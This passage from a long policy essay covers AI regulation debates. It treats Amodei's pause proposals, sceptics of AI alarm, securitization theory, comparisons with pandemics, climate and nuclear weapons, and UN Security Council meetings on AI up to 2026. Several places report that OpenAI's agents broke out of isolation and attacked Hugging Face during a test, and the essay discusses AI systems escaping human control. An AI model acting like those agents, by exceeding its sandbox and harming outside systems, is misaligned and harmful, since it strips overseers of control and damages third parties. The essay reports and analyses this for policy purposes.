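Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. After training a leading model, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wanted a law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

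### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Experts have warned about their own work before. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. But the biotechnology industry barely existed then, so the biologists had little money at stake. By contrast, Amodei runs a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his first essay.

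That timing made critics suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the company winning the race should set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

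The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. One of them, METR, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. The article also says Anthropic agreed to pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either evaluator has hidden anything, but they are a good reason for governments to choose and pay evaluators themselves.

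Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small one can't.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, rejects the idea that warnings about AI risk are a corporate plot. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Amodei discussed the risk in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company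 when he left in 2024.

Alexander gives strong evidence that the experts who warn about AI are sincere, but weaker evidence about who would benefit, because people can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them. Experts may also have an interest in playing down the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the highest prize in computer science with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

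A proposal's contents are better evidence than guesses about motives. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the claim that they would crush small start-ups, although they could hinder a newcomer that was catching up. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they followed the rules. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite of both.

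Anthropic has not yet made a large sacrifice, though. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the training delay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, partly because Amodei had mentioned that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software. Some investors evidently read his essay about danger as promotion for Anthropic's products.

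A warning can be correct even when a company profits from it. In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the scientists were right about the damage, and governments could trust them because the measurements did not come from DuPont. By contrast, much of the evidence about the most capable AI models still comes from the companies that build them.

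### Experts who reject the alarm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas such as medicine.

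The UN panel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly people are adopting AI. It points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these people use it only lightly, citing a 2024 study which found that Americans used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. That figure is old, but the distinction between trying a tool and depending on it still matters.

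Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by training alone. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will go to a customer or a fraud victim, so email filters and bank checks are also needed to stop fraud. They want governments to invest in such defences. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and make society depend on those companies never failing.

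Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences is convincing however AI develops. Slow adoption is less reassuring about accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before most people could use the more capable of the models involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary computer security should have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had tried to isolate them and failed.

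LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals have. In 2024, he compared urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about the safety of jet airliners, which engineers could make safe only once they knew how to build them. He may be right about the path to human-level AI, but AI systems don't need human-level intelligence to break into computers, as events in 2026 showed.

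Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks that language models are unreliable and that making them larger won't fix this. Yet in 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause and told the US Senate that AI needed a dedicated regulator. He sees unreliability itself as a danger. So people who doubt how capable AI will become don't always oppose regulation.

Another group of scholars objects to the political effects of talking about catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the 2023 call for a pause by arguing that it drew attention away from harms AI companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They also argued that describing AI as a powerful mind hides the people and companies responsible for it and increases the influence of those who claim they can control it.

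In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms, in experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The distraction argument therefore looks weak for public opinion. The experiments don't show whether lawmakers divide their limited time differently, or whether fear of catastrophe gives companies more power.

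### Disputes about evidence and disputes about values

More research could settle some of these disagreements. Others would remain even if experts agreed on the facts.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI agents get past a company's security? | Evidence | Repeated tests and access to logs |
| Can language models lead to human-level AI? | Evidence | Results over the next few years |
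| Would a far more capable AI system escape control? | Evidence, much of it too dangerous to collect | Tests on weaker systems and better theory |
| Should a few companies and governments control the strongest models? | Evidence and values | Research on concentrated power, then a political decision |
| How much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical progress? | Values | A political decision |

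Some disputes about evidence may last a long time. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their differences for eight weeks. Their estimates barely converged. At the end, the median probability given to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group expected events before 2030 to close much of the gap. They differed less about the next thousand years, over which both groups thought a very bad outcome from AI was reasonably likely.

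Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. A probability that experts can't justify is a poor basis for a precise cost estimate. But a government that refuses to use any estimate must still decide whether to act, and doing nothing implies that it thinks the danger is small or distant.

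In a comment that thezvi quotes, Nate Soares compares AI to a bridge. If some engineers thought the chance of collapse was between 2 and 20 per cent and others thought it was above 90 per cent, officials would close the bridge without waiting for them to agree. The comparison works for people who accept either estimate and think even 2 per cent is too high. But drivers can usually take another road when a bridge closes, while some patients can't wait for a treatment that AI might help discover. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

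## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Officials deciding how much risk to accept usually think of their own country first. On 4 March 2020, Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment to protect its own people from COVID-19, although Italy, which then had Europe's worst outbreak, was asking its neighbours for them. German customs officers held up a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland, which the virus also threatened.

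The German government treated the nation as the referent object, securitization theory's term for what is to be protected. Choosing the nation can make securitization go wrong even when the danger is real and governments act quickly, because measures that protect one country may leave others more exposed or turn people's attention from the danger to a rival.

### Export bans, emergency powers and borders

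By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly of medical supplies. For a few weeks, a ban can help the country that imposes it. When 80 governments do the same, countries that make no masks go without, and even those that make them may run out of imported parts.

The same pattern appeared with vaccines a year later. India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when it was recording up to 400,000 new cases a day. The international programme that supplied poorer countries relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer and expected to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. Rich countries had already bought far more than they needed. Sam Moore and colleagues estimated with a model that full sharing of vaccines would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths worldwide by the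 end of 2021. No Indian government could easily have exported vaccines during that wave, so the case for sharing was much stronger for countries with doses to spare.

Some governments also used the emergency against their own citizens. In October 2020, the American organisation Freedom House reported that democracy and human rights had deteriorated in 80 countries since the pandemic began. Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. He gave up that power in June 2020, but further emergencies followed, and in May 2022 his government replaced the pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine. Despite these powers, Hungary had one of the highest reported COVID-19 death rates in the world.

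National security thinking has also been misapplied to climate change, though with milder results. In 2003, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall wrote a report for the Pentagon that imagined an abrupt change in the climate, in which they expected the United States and Australia to build "defensive fortresses" around themselves. Such defenses would not reduce emissions, and most people who move because of the climate will never reach a foreign border. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that up to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050.

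The Transnational Institute, a research group critical of border enforcement, calculated that from 2013 to 2018 seven rich countries with high emissions spent 2.3 times as much on borders and immigration control as on climate finance for poorer countries. This shows that these governments find it easier to pay for protecting their borders than for helping poorer countries with climate change. It doesn't show that talk of climate security changed their spending, because they would have guarded their borders anyway.

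A country can also treat its way of life as the thing to protect. McLaren and Corry (2023) argue that this shifts policy from fast emissions cuts towards geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate system), because a promised future technology seems less threatening to people's identities than giving up cars or cheap flights.

### Why great powers put themselves first

Macrosecuritization is meant to avoid these misfires by protecting something larger than a state. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver set out the idea in a 2009 article. They had noticed that one very large security claim can organise many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for instance, governments presented local conflicts from Korea to Angola as part of the struggle between communism and the West.

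Claims on behalf of all humanity are harder to sustain. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), Buzan and Wæver thought that people hold on to middle-sized groups, such as nations and civilisations, more firmly than to humanity. This may be because humanity, unlike a nation, has no outsiders to contrast itself with. An AI system beyond human control might become such an outsider, but only if people believed it was dangerous.

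The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to protect humanity in the doctoral thesis he completed shortly before his death in a fire in Montreal in March 2023. The memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reprints his abstract. His argument has four steps:

1. No world government can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so the great powers decide what happens.
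2. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of a danger. In one, humanity is at risk and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is at risk and must be stronger than its rivals.
3. Three conditions affect which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people making each claim have at home, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat.
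4. If the first account prevails, the great powers may agree on exceptional measures. If the second does, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and macrosecuritization fails.

Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority warned that humanity's survival was at stake and proposed a solution, but states did too little to remove the danger. He looked at ten attempts and found that four had at least partly succeeded.

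| Great powers came at least partly to agree | Great powers did not agree |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | A ban on all nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke after a nuclear war) | Climate change, counted as two cases: global warming and the later "climate emergency" |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Loss of biodiversity |
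| | Artificial intelligence |

He studied three of these closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty on biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

Early negotiations over atomic weapons show how the two accounts compete. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each country invoked humanity in its proposal, but the proposal would have left its rival weaker during the transition. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

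The biological weapons case looks better. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty opened for signature in 1972. But Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether it was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The treaty was at most a partial success by the stricter test of whether measures reduced the danger.

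The theory is also somewhat circular. If success means that the great powers agreed and acted, their agreement can't explain the success. The explanation therefore rests on the three conditions, and ten cases are a small sample for testing them.

A simpler explanation for most of the four successes is that the great powers had to give up little. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons required other countries to give something up. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it abandoned biological ones, and affordable substitutes existed for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. On this reading, leaders protect humanity when their own country has to give up little, whichever account they find more convincing.

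### How the bomb became permanent

States can also become attached to a technology before they agree that it is dangerous. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist.

The author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, gives timing as the first reason. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, military plans and budgets around the bomb. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while it is new but hard to change by the time people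 know its harms.

The second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making the worst possible war far more destructive. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the expected harm to other countries and later generations, and the next generation then faces the same temptation. This is consistent with surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war could well kill them, but few named it among their country's biggest problems.

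The author thinks AI might follow the same path, and borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company or government that cares mainly about the next few years may always find one more step worthwhile.

The summary raises the possibility that the work of making advanced AI systems reliably do what people want may never quite end, as with medicine, or that a solution may stop working later. Many people expect the danger from AI to end once researchers learn how to do this, but in either case AI would resemble nuclear deterrence, with a moderate risk each year that continues indefinitely.

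Lock-in is probably a greater problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, because hospitals, companies and armed forces can all come to depend on AI, whereas warheads mostly stay in storage. Lock-in isn't absolute, though. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and South Africa dismantled all of its own.

### Twenty-five American texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which account of AI prevails in the United States. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used software to mark passages with 30 labels, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together. They then read the passages in context.

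Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The table shows each label's share of all labels in the document.

| Label | 2019 commission | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

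Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the commission's approach as threat-based securitization because it treated AI as a strategic asset in a contest with China. They class Biden's order as risk-based because it dealt with dangers to be managed over time, in areas such as biotechnology and infrastructure. Two of the 25 texts used neither kind of security language.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each institution's purpose. They also suggest that Donald Trump's first administration favoured the language of threat and Biden's the language of risk, but call this inconclusive, partly because a Trump order from 2020 reads much like Biden's. A national security commission could hardly have left out adversaries, so the contrast reflects who was writing more than the direction of American policy.

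Counting words can also hide how exceptional a measure is. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to impose a requirement that sounds like ordinary regulation. Developers of very large models had to report their training and test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Most of the scientific and technical texts in the study focused on protecting humanity. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 used the language of threat. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, warned of catastrophe but called for research and international rules rather than emergency powers.

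Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took the other side in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that "the United States must win". A critic who applies Sears's theory to the essay counts 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", 3 refer to a race with China and only 1 clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity.

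The critic mainly objects that the essay could help cause the race it predicts. If Washington treats AI as a contest for survival, Beijing has reason to do the same, and a joint pause or a shared project becomes much harder to negotiate. If China believed that an American system would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack first. The critic also points out that, by Aschenbrenner's own account, superintelligence may need an enormous state-funded project, which governments might never pay for without the alarm about China.

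Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable. A country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement. He hoped that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety. The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that a leader would use that time for safety. It started from fear of a German bomb, but it continued after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost none of his colleagues did.

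The word counts are weak evidence for the critic's case, since a writer can argue for protecting humanity without using the word. The argument about a self-fulfilling race is better, though it doesn't establish how much one essay matters. Five months after the essay came out, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, but Congress had already worried about Chinese technology for years.

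### A prize that a virus doesn't offer

States expect leading in AI to give them power. A lead could bring faster economic growth, better weapons and an advantage in espionage. The United States and China were both still seeking one in 2026, even as they agreed to talk about the danger. Pandemics and climate change offer states much smaller gains, such as the goodwill some governments earned from vaccines and the Arctic shipping routes that melting ice may open for Russia. Fossil fuels do bring wealth, which makes emissions cuts costly, but burning the most coal doesn't give a country power over the others.

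This changes what restraint costs. A country that cuts emissions alone pays for a benefit that others share, and it can usually afford the mistake. A government that stops developing AI alone may fear that a rival will dominate it. A simple inequality describes the choice. A government continues if

q × R > p × H

R is how bad it would be to fall behind, and q is how much continuing reduces the chance of that. H is how bad a catastrophe would be, and p is how much continuing raises its chance. Suppose R is 100 and H is 1,000, and continuing makes falling behind 30 percentage points less likely, so q × R is 30. If continuing makes a catastrophe 2 points more likely, p × H is 20 and the government continues. If it makes one 5 points more likely, p × H is 50 and the government stops.

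The numbers are invented, but they show that a government doesn't need to care about humanity to stop. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill its own citizens too, so it only has to believe that p is high enough. Evidence about loss of control therefore matters even to nationalists. An agreement that each side can verify also helps, because a government worries less about falling behind if its rival has stopped too.

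The inequality leaves out people who would gain personally from the race. A company head or general might value the prize more than the country does, which is one reason Sears paid attention to who influences leaders at home.

### Whether the bomb is a better comparison

Nuclear weapons are a much better comparison for AI than a pandemic or climate change when it comes to rivalry. The bomb offered power to whoever got it first, scientists warned about their own work, and each side feared that the other would cheat. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* treats the bomb as a reference case for any technology that reshapes human affairs.

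The history of nuclear weapons is only somewhat encouraging. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine do today. Export controls, inspections and American security guarantees helped limit their spread. The nuclear powers have also avoided nuclear war for eight decades, though chance probably played a part.

In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) thinks nuclear states also keep their weapons because the weapons have become part of how they see themselves. He cites war games about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange. We can't calculate the real probability of such an exchange from war games, but these results make it hard to call deterrence safe.

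The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on other points. Governments built the bomb in secret, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Inspectors can look for uranium plants, but someone can copy a finished model in hours. Unlike a warhead, which does nothing until someone launches it, an AI agent can cause harm that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

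Biological weapons may be a closer match for advanced AI than bombs are in one respect. They can spread back to the country that used them, which made them less attractive to generals. Leaders would likewise want advanced AI less if they came to believe it might harm their own country, and more if they believed they could control it.

### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't think national security and the protection of humanity always conflict. A government worried about terrorism might require companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA or to limit what AI models reveal about making viruses. This would protect its own citizens, but everyone else would benefit too. Even a measure against a rival can have this effect. If the United States made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, criminals would also find the models harder to steal.

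They see biological weapons as a precedent, because the United States ended its programme partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and an international treaty followed. Lewis-Jones reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. He thinks protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national interest.

This reply works for dangers that threaten every country in the same way, such as terrorists with a virus or an AI system that nobody controls. It doesn't work when a government responds by racing faster to build AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national security can lead states to militarise AI, take less care, or even consider bombing a rival's data centres. They conclude that what matters most is how governments describe the threat and which measures they choose. Judged by the choice of measures, South Korea's investment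 in virus testing after MERS would pass and Germany's ban on mask exports would not.

### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that "humanity" is a neutral thing to protect. Colonial governments excluded many people from the category and treated them as part of nature. The word also obscures large differences in how exposed people are to a danger and how much they contributed to it. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would do so in its own interest. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from using a future technology to destroy civilisation.

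Sears took this objection seriously. In a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between people.

The objection applies to AI too. Many of the people who warn on humanity's behalf run or advise a few American companies, while most of humanity has no say in what those companies build. This is a reason to include more countries in the decision, but not a reason to doubt that everyone could die. In the Security Council's climate debates from 2007 on, China and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, similarly argued that climate change was a matter for bodies such as the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

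### The case for ordinary politics

The Copenhagen School usually prefers to return an issue to ordinary politics. Holland and Jarvis (2024), in *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory*, argue that this preference assumes ordinary life is safe, which it wasn't in Britain in 2020. The British public had accepted the danger before ministers tried to persuade them of it. Over half the population wanted more emergency measures than the government had introduced, and one study found that more than 97 per cent of people complied well with the rules in June 2020.

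Holland and Jarvis also describe how the government reopened the economy by labelling workplaces "COVID-secure". Businesses put up screens, marked two-metre gaps on the floor, judged their own compliance and displayed a certificate. The virus spread largely through the air, so people could still catch it in a certified workplace. Returning to normal too early was dangerous. An AI company that certified its own models could offer the same false comfort.

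They cover only Britain during a short period, and its emergency rules had a clear purpose that most people could understand. Their evidence shows that exceptional measures are sometimes right, but not that such measures suit a danger like AI, which may last for decades and which people disagree about far more.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather move AI from risk-based securitization into ordinary politics over time. Constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently unsafe and accept surveillance as normal. Drug companies and aircraft makers already report test results to regulators, who could ask the same of AI companies without anyone declaring an emergency. Probably only stronger measures, such as government control over every system above a certain level of ability, would require treating AI as a security issue first.

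There are good practical reasons for this preference. Courts and journalists can examine an ordinary law, and companies can challenge its mistakes. A rival government has less reason to feel threatened by a safety inspectorate than by a military project. Secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to find out whether a model is dangerous.

The main weakness of ordinary politics is that it is slow. Even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took 17 months to pass a law. An AI system escaping human control would leave much less time to respond.

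Legislators can prepare for this without declaring an emergency in advance. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 gave ministers unusual powers, but Parliament set most of them to expire after two years and could vote on them every six months. An AI law could let a regulator stop a dangerous training run immediately and require a court to review the order within days.

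## How the two comparisons fare against AI politics since 2023

In July 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency power to order a company to slow or shut down one of its most powerful AI systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

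If AI politics resembles climate politics, the bill will probably stay where it is or pass in a much weaker form. If it resembles the politics of COVID-19, governments will probably take similar powers within weeks of a serious shock. The two comparisons also lead to different predictions on other points, so events since 2023 can be evidence for or against each.

### Predictions that could fail

| | If AI politics follows climate change | If AI politics follows a pandemic |
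|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Debates recur without a binding decision | Little interest before a shock, a resolution within months of it |
| Language | Governments speak of risks to manage over time | Governments speak of an emergency |
| National measures | Regulation grows slowly through ordinary law | Few before a shock, exceptional ones within weeks of it |
| Obstacles | Countries with most to lose from limits resist them | Each country protects itself first |
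| Later years | The same arguments continue | Measures lapse, and negotiators weaken the agreement meant to replace them |

The pandemic column is based on COVID-19, because predictions based on HIV/AIDS would be much closer to those for climate change. A ban on training large models within weeks of an accident would count against the climate comparison, and a body of AI law that existed before any accident would count against the pandemic one. The best candidate for a shock so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

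### Debates and summits in 2023 and 2024

The UN Security Council first met on AI on 18 July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Britain held the presidency, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Jack Clark of Anthropic and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi also spoke. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all, as it had with climate change.

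In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves, but no government could enforce the promise.

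American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI that same month, in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the meeting achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its limits on exports of advanced chips. But six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

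The United States called the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that members had also met informally since the first, including at a meeting on hate speech and disinformation that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised.

The December meeting was mostly about how people and armies might use AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke of cyberattacks and of repressive governments that target journalists. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Yann LeCun told members there was no evidence that AI in its current form posed any existential risk. Ecuador's foreign minister called a panel like the IPCC an "interesting" option. Russia warned against rules led by the West.

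All this activity is a problem for the pandemic comparison, which predicts little interest before a shock. ChatGPT doesn't fit as the shock, because it surprised people without doing the sudden harm that defines a focusing event. If it does count, exceptional measures should have followed in 2023. The climate comparison fits better, since governments debated AI repeatedly and made promises that nobody could enforce.

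### From safety to action and impact

The summits soon changed their emphasis. France called the third one, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. That week Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India called the fourth summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and gave much of the programme to economic development and access to the technology.

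The AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France led only to non-binding pledges, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV. This looks like the climate pattern, but UN climate conferences have always kept climate as their subject. Safety stopped being the focus of the AI summits within two years, though no scientific assessment had found that the danger had passed. Interest in pandemic preparedness fades in a similar way, but usually after an outbreak, whereas interest in AI safety faded without a comparable event.

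South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Security Council's third formal meeting on AI on 24 September 2025. Greece's prime minister compared governing AI with governing nuclear weapons, while Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally, while China's deputy foreign minister wanted the UN to have a central role. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes the same division among members between those who wanted central governance and those who wanted national rules.

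A month earlier, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Isabella Wilkinson of the London think tank Chatham House called the new bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless".

### The Security Council after the attack

France called the Security Council's fourth formal meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It was the Council's first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. AI had also become a common subject in the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it there that month, up from five in 2022.

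Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and called for governments to license frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to race, and said they can slow down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to set limits. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report. Amodei made three more modest suggestions, which dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) sets out:

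- narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- tests that keep pace with AI development
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face disagreed with the alarm, saying that fear and images from science fiction lead to poor decisions and that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries having far more powerful AI than everyone else. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

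Kratsios then answered for the United States that concern about control was "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, though a lack of understanding could equally be a reason to slow down. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted more cooperation and open-source AI, and said that large technology companies should accept legal regulation. Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

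Apart from France, Britain was the most receptive of the permanent members. Ed Miliband said the company heads were right to tell governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei had made a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, directly to the audience with the power to authorize action. At least one member with a veto rejected it. No account of the four meetings mentions a resolution, and one would have been major news.

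The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* says that the Security Council's permanent members don't agree enough to create a new body or agenda item on AI. It also says the Council hasn't worked out when an AI danger would count as a threat to peace under Article 39. The paper recommends using existing arrangements, such as adding AI to the Council's work on particular countries. Supporters of climate security took the same route when they put climate into mission mandates, and that language is now disappearing as missions close.

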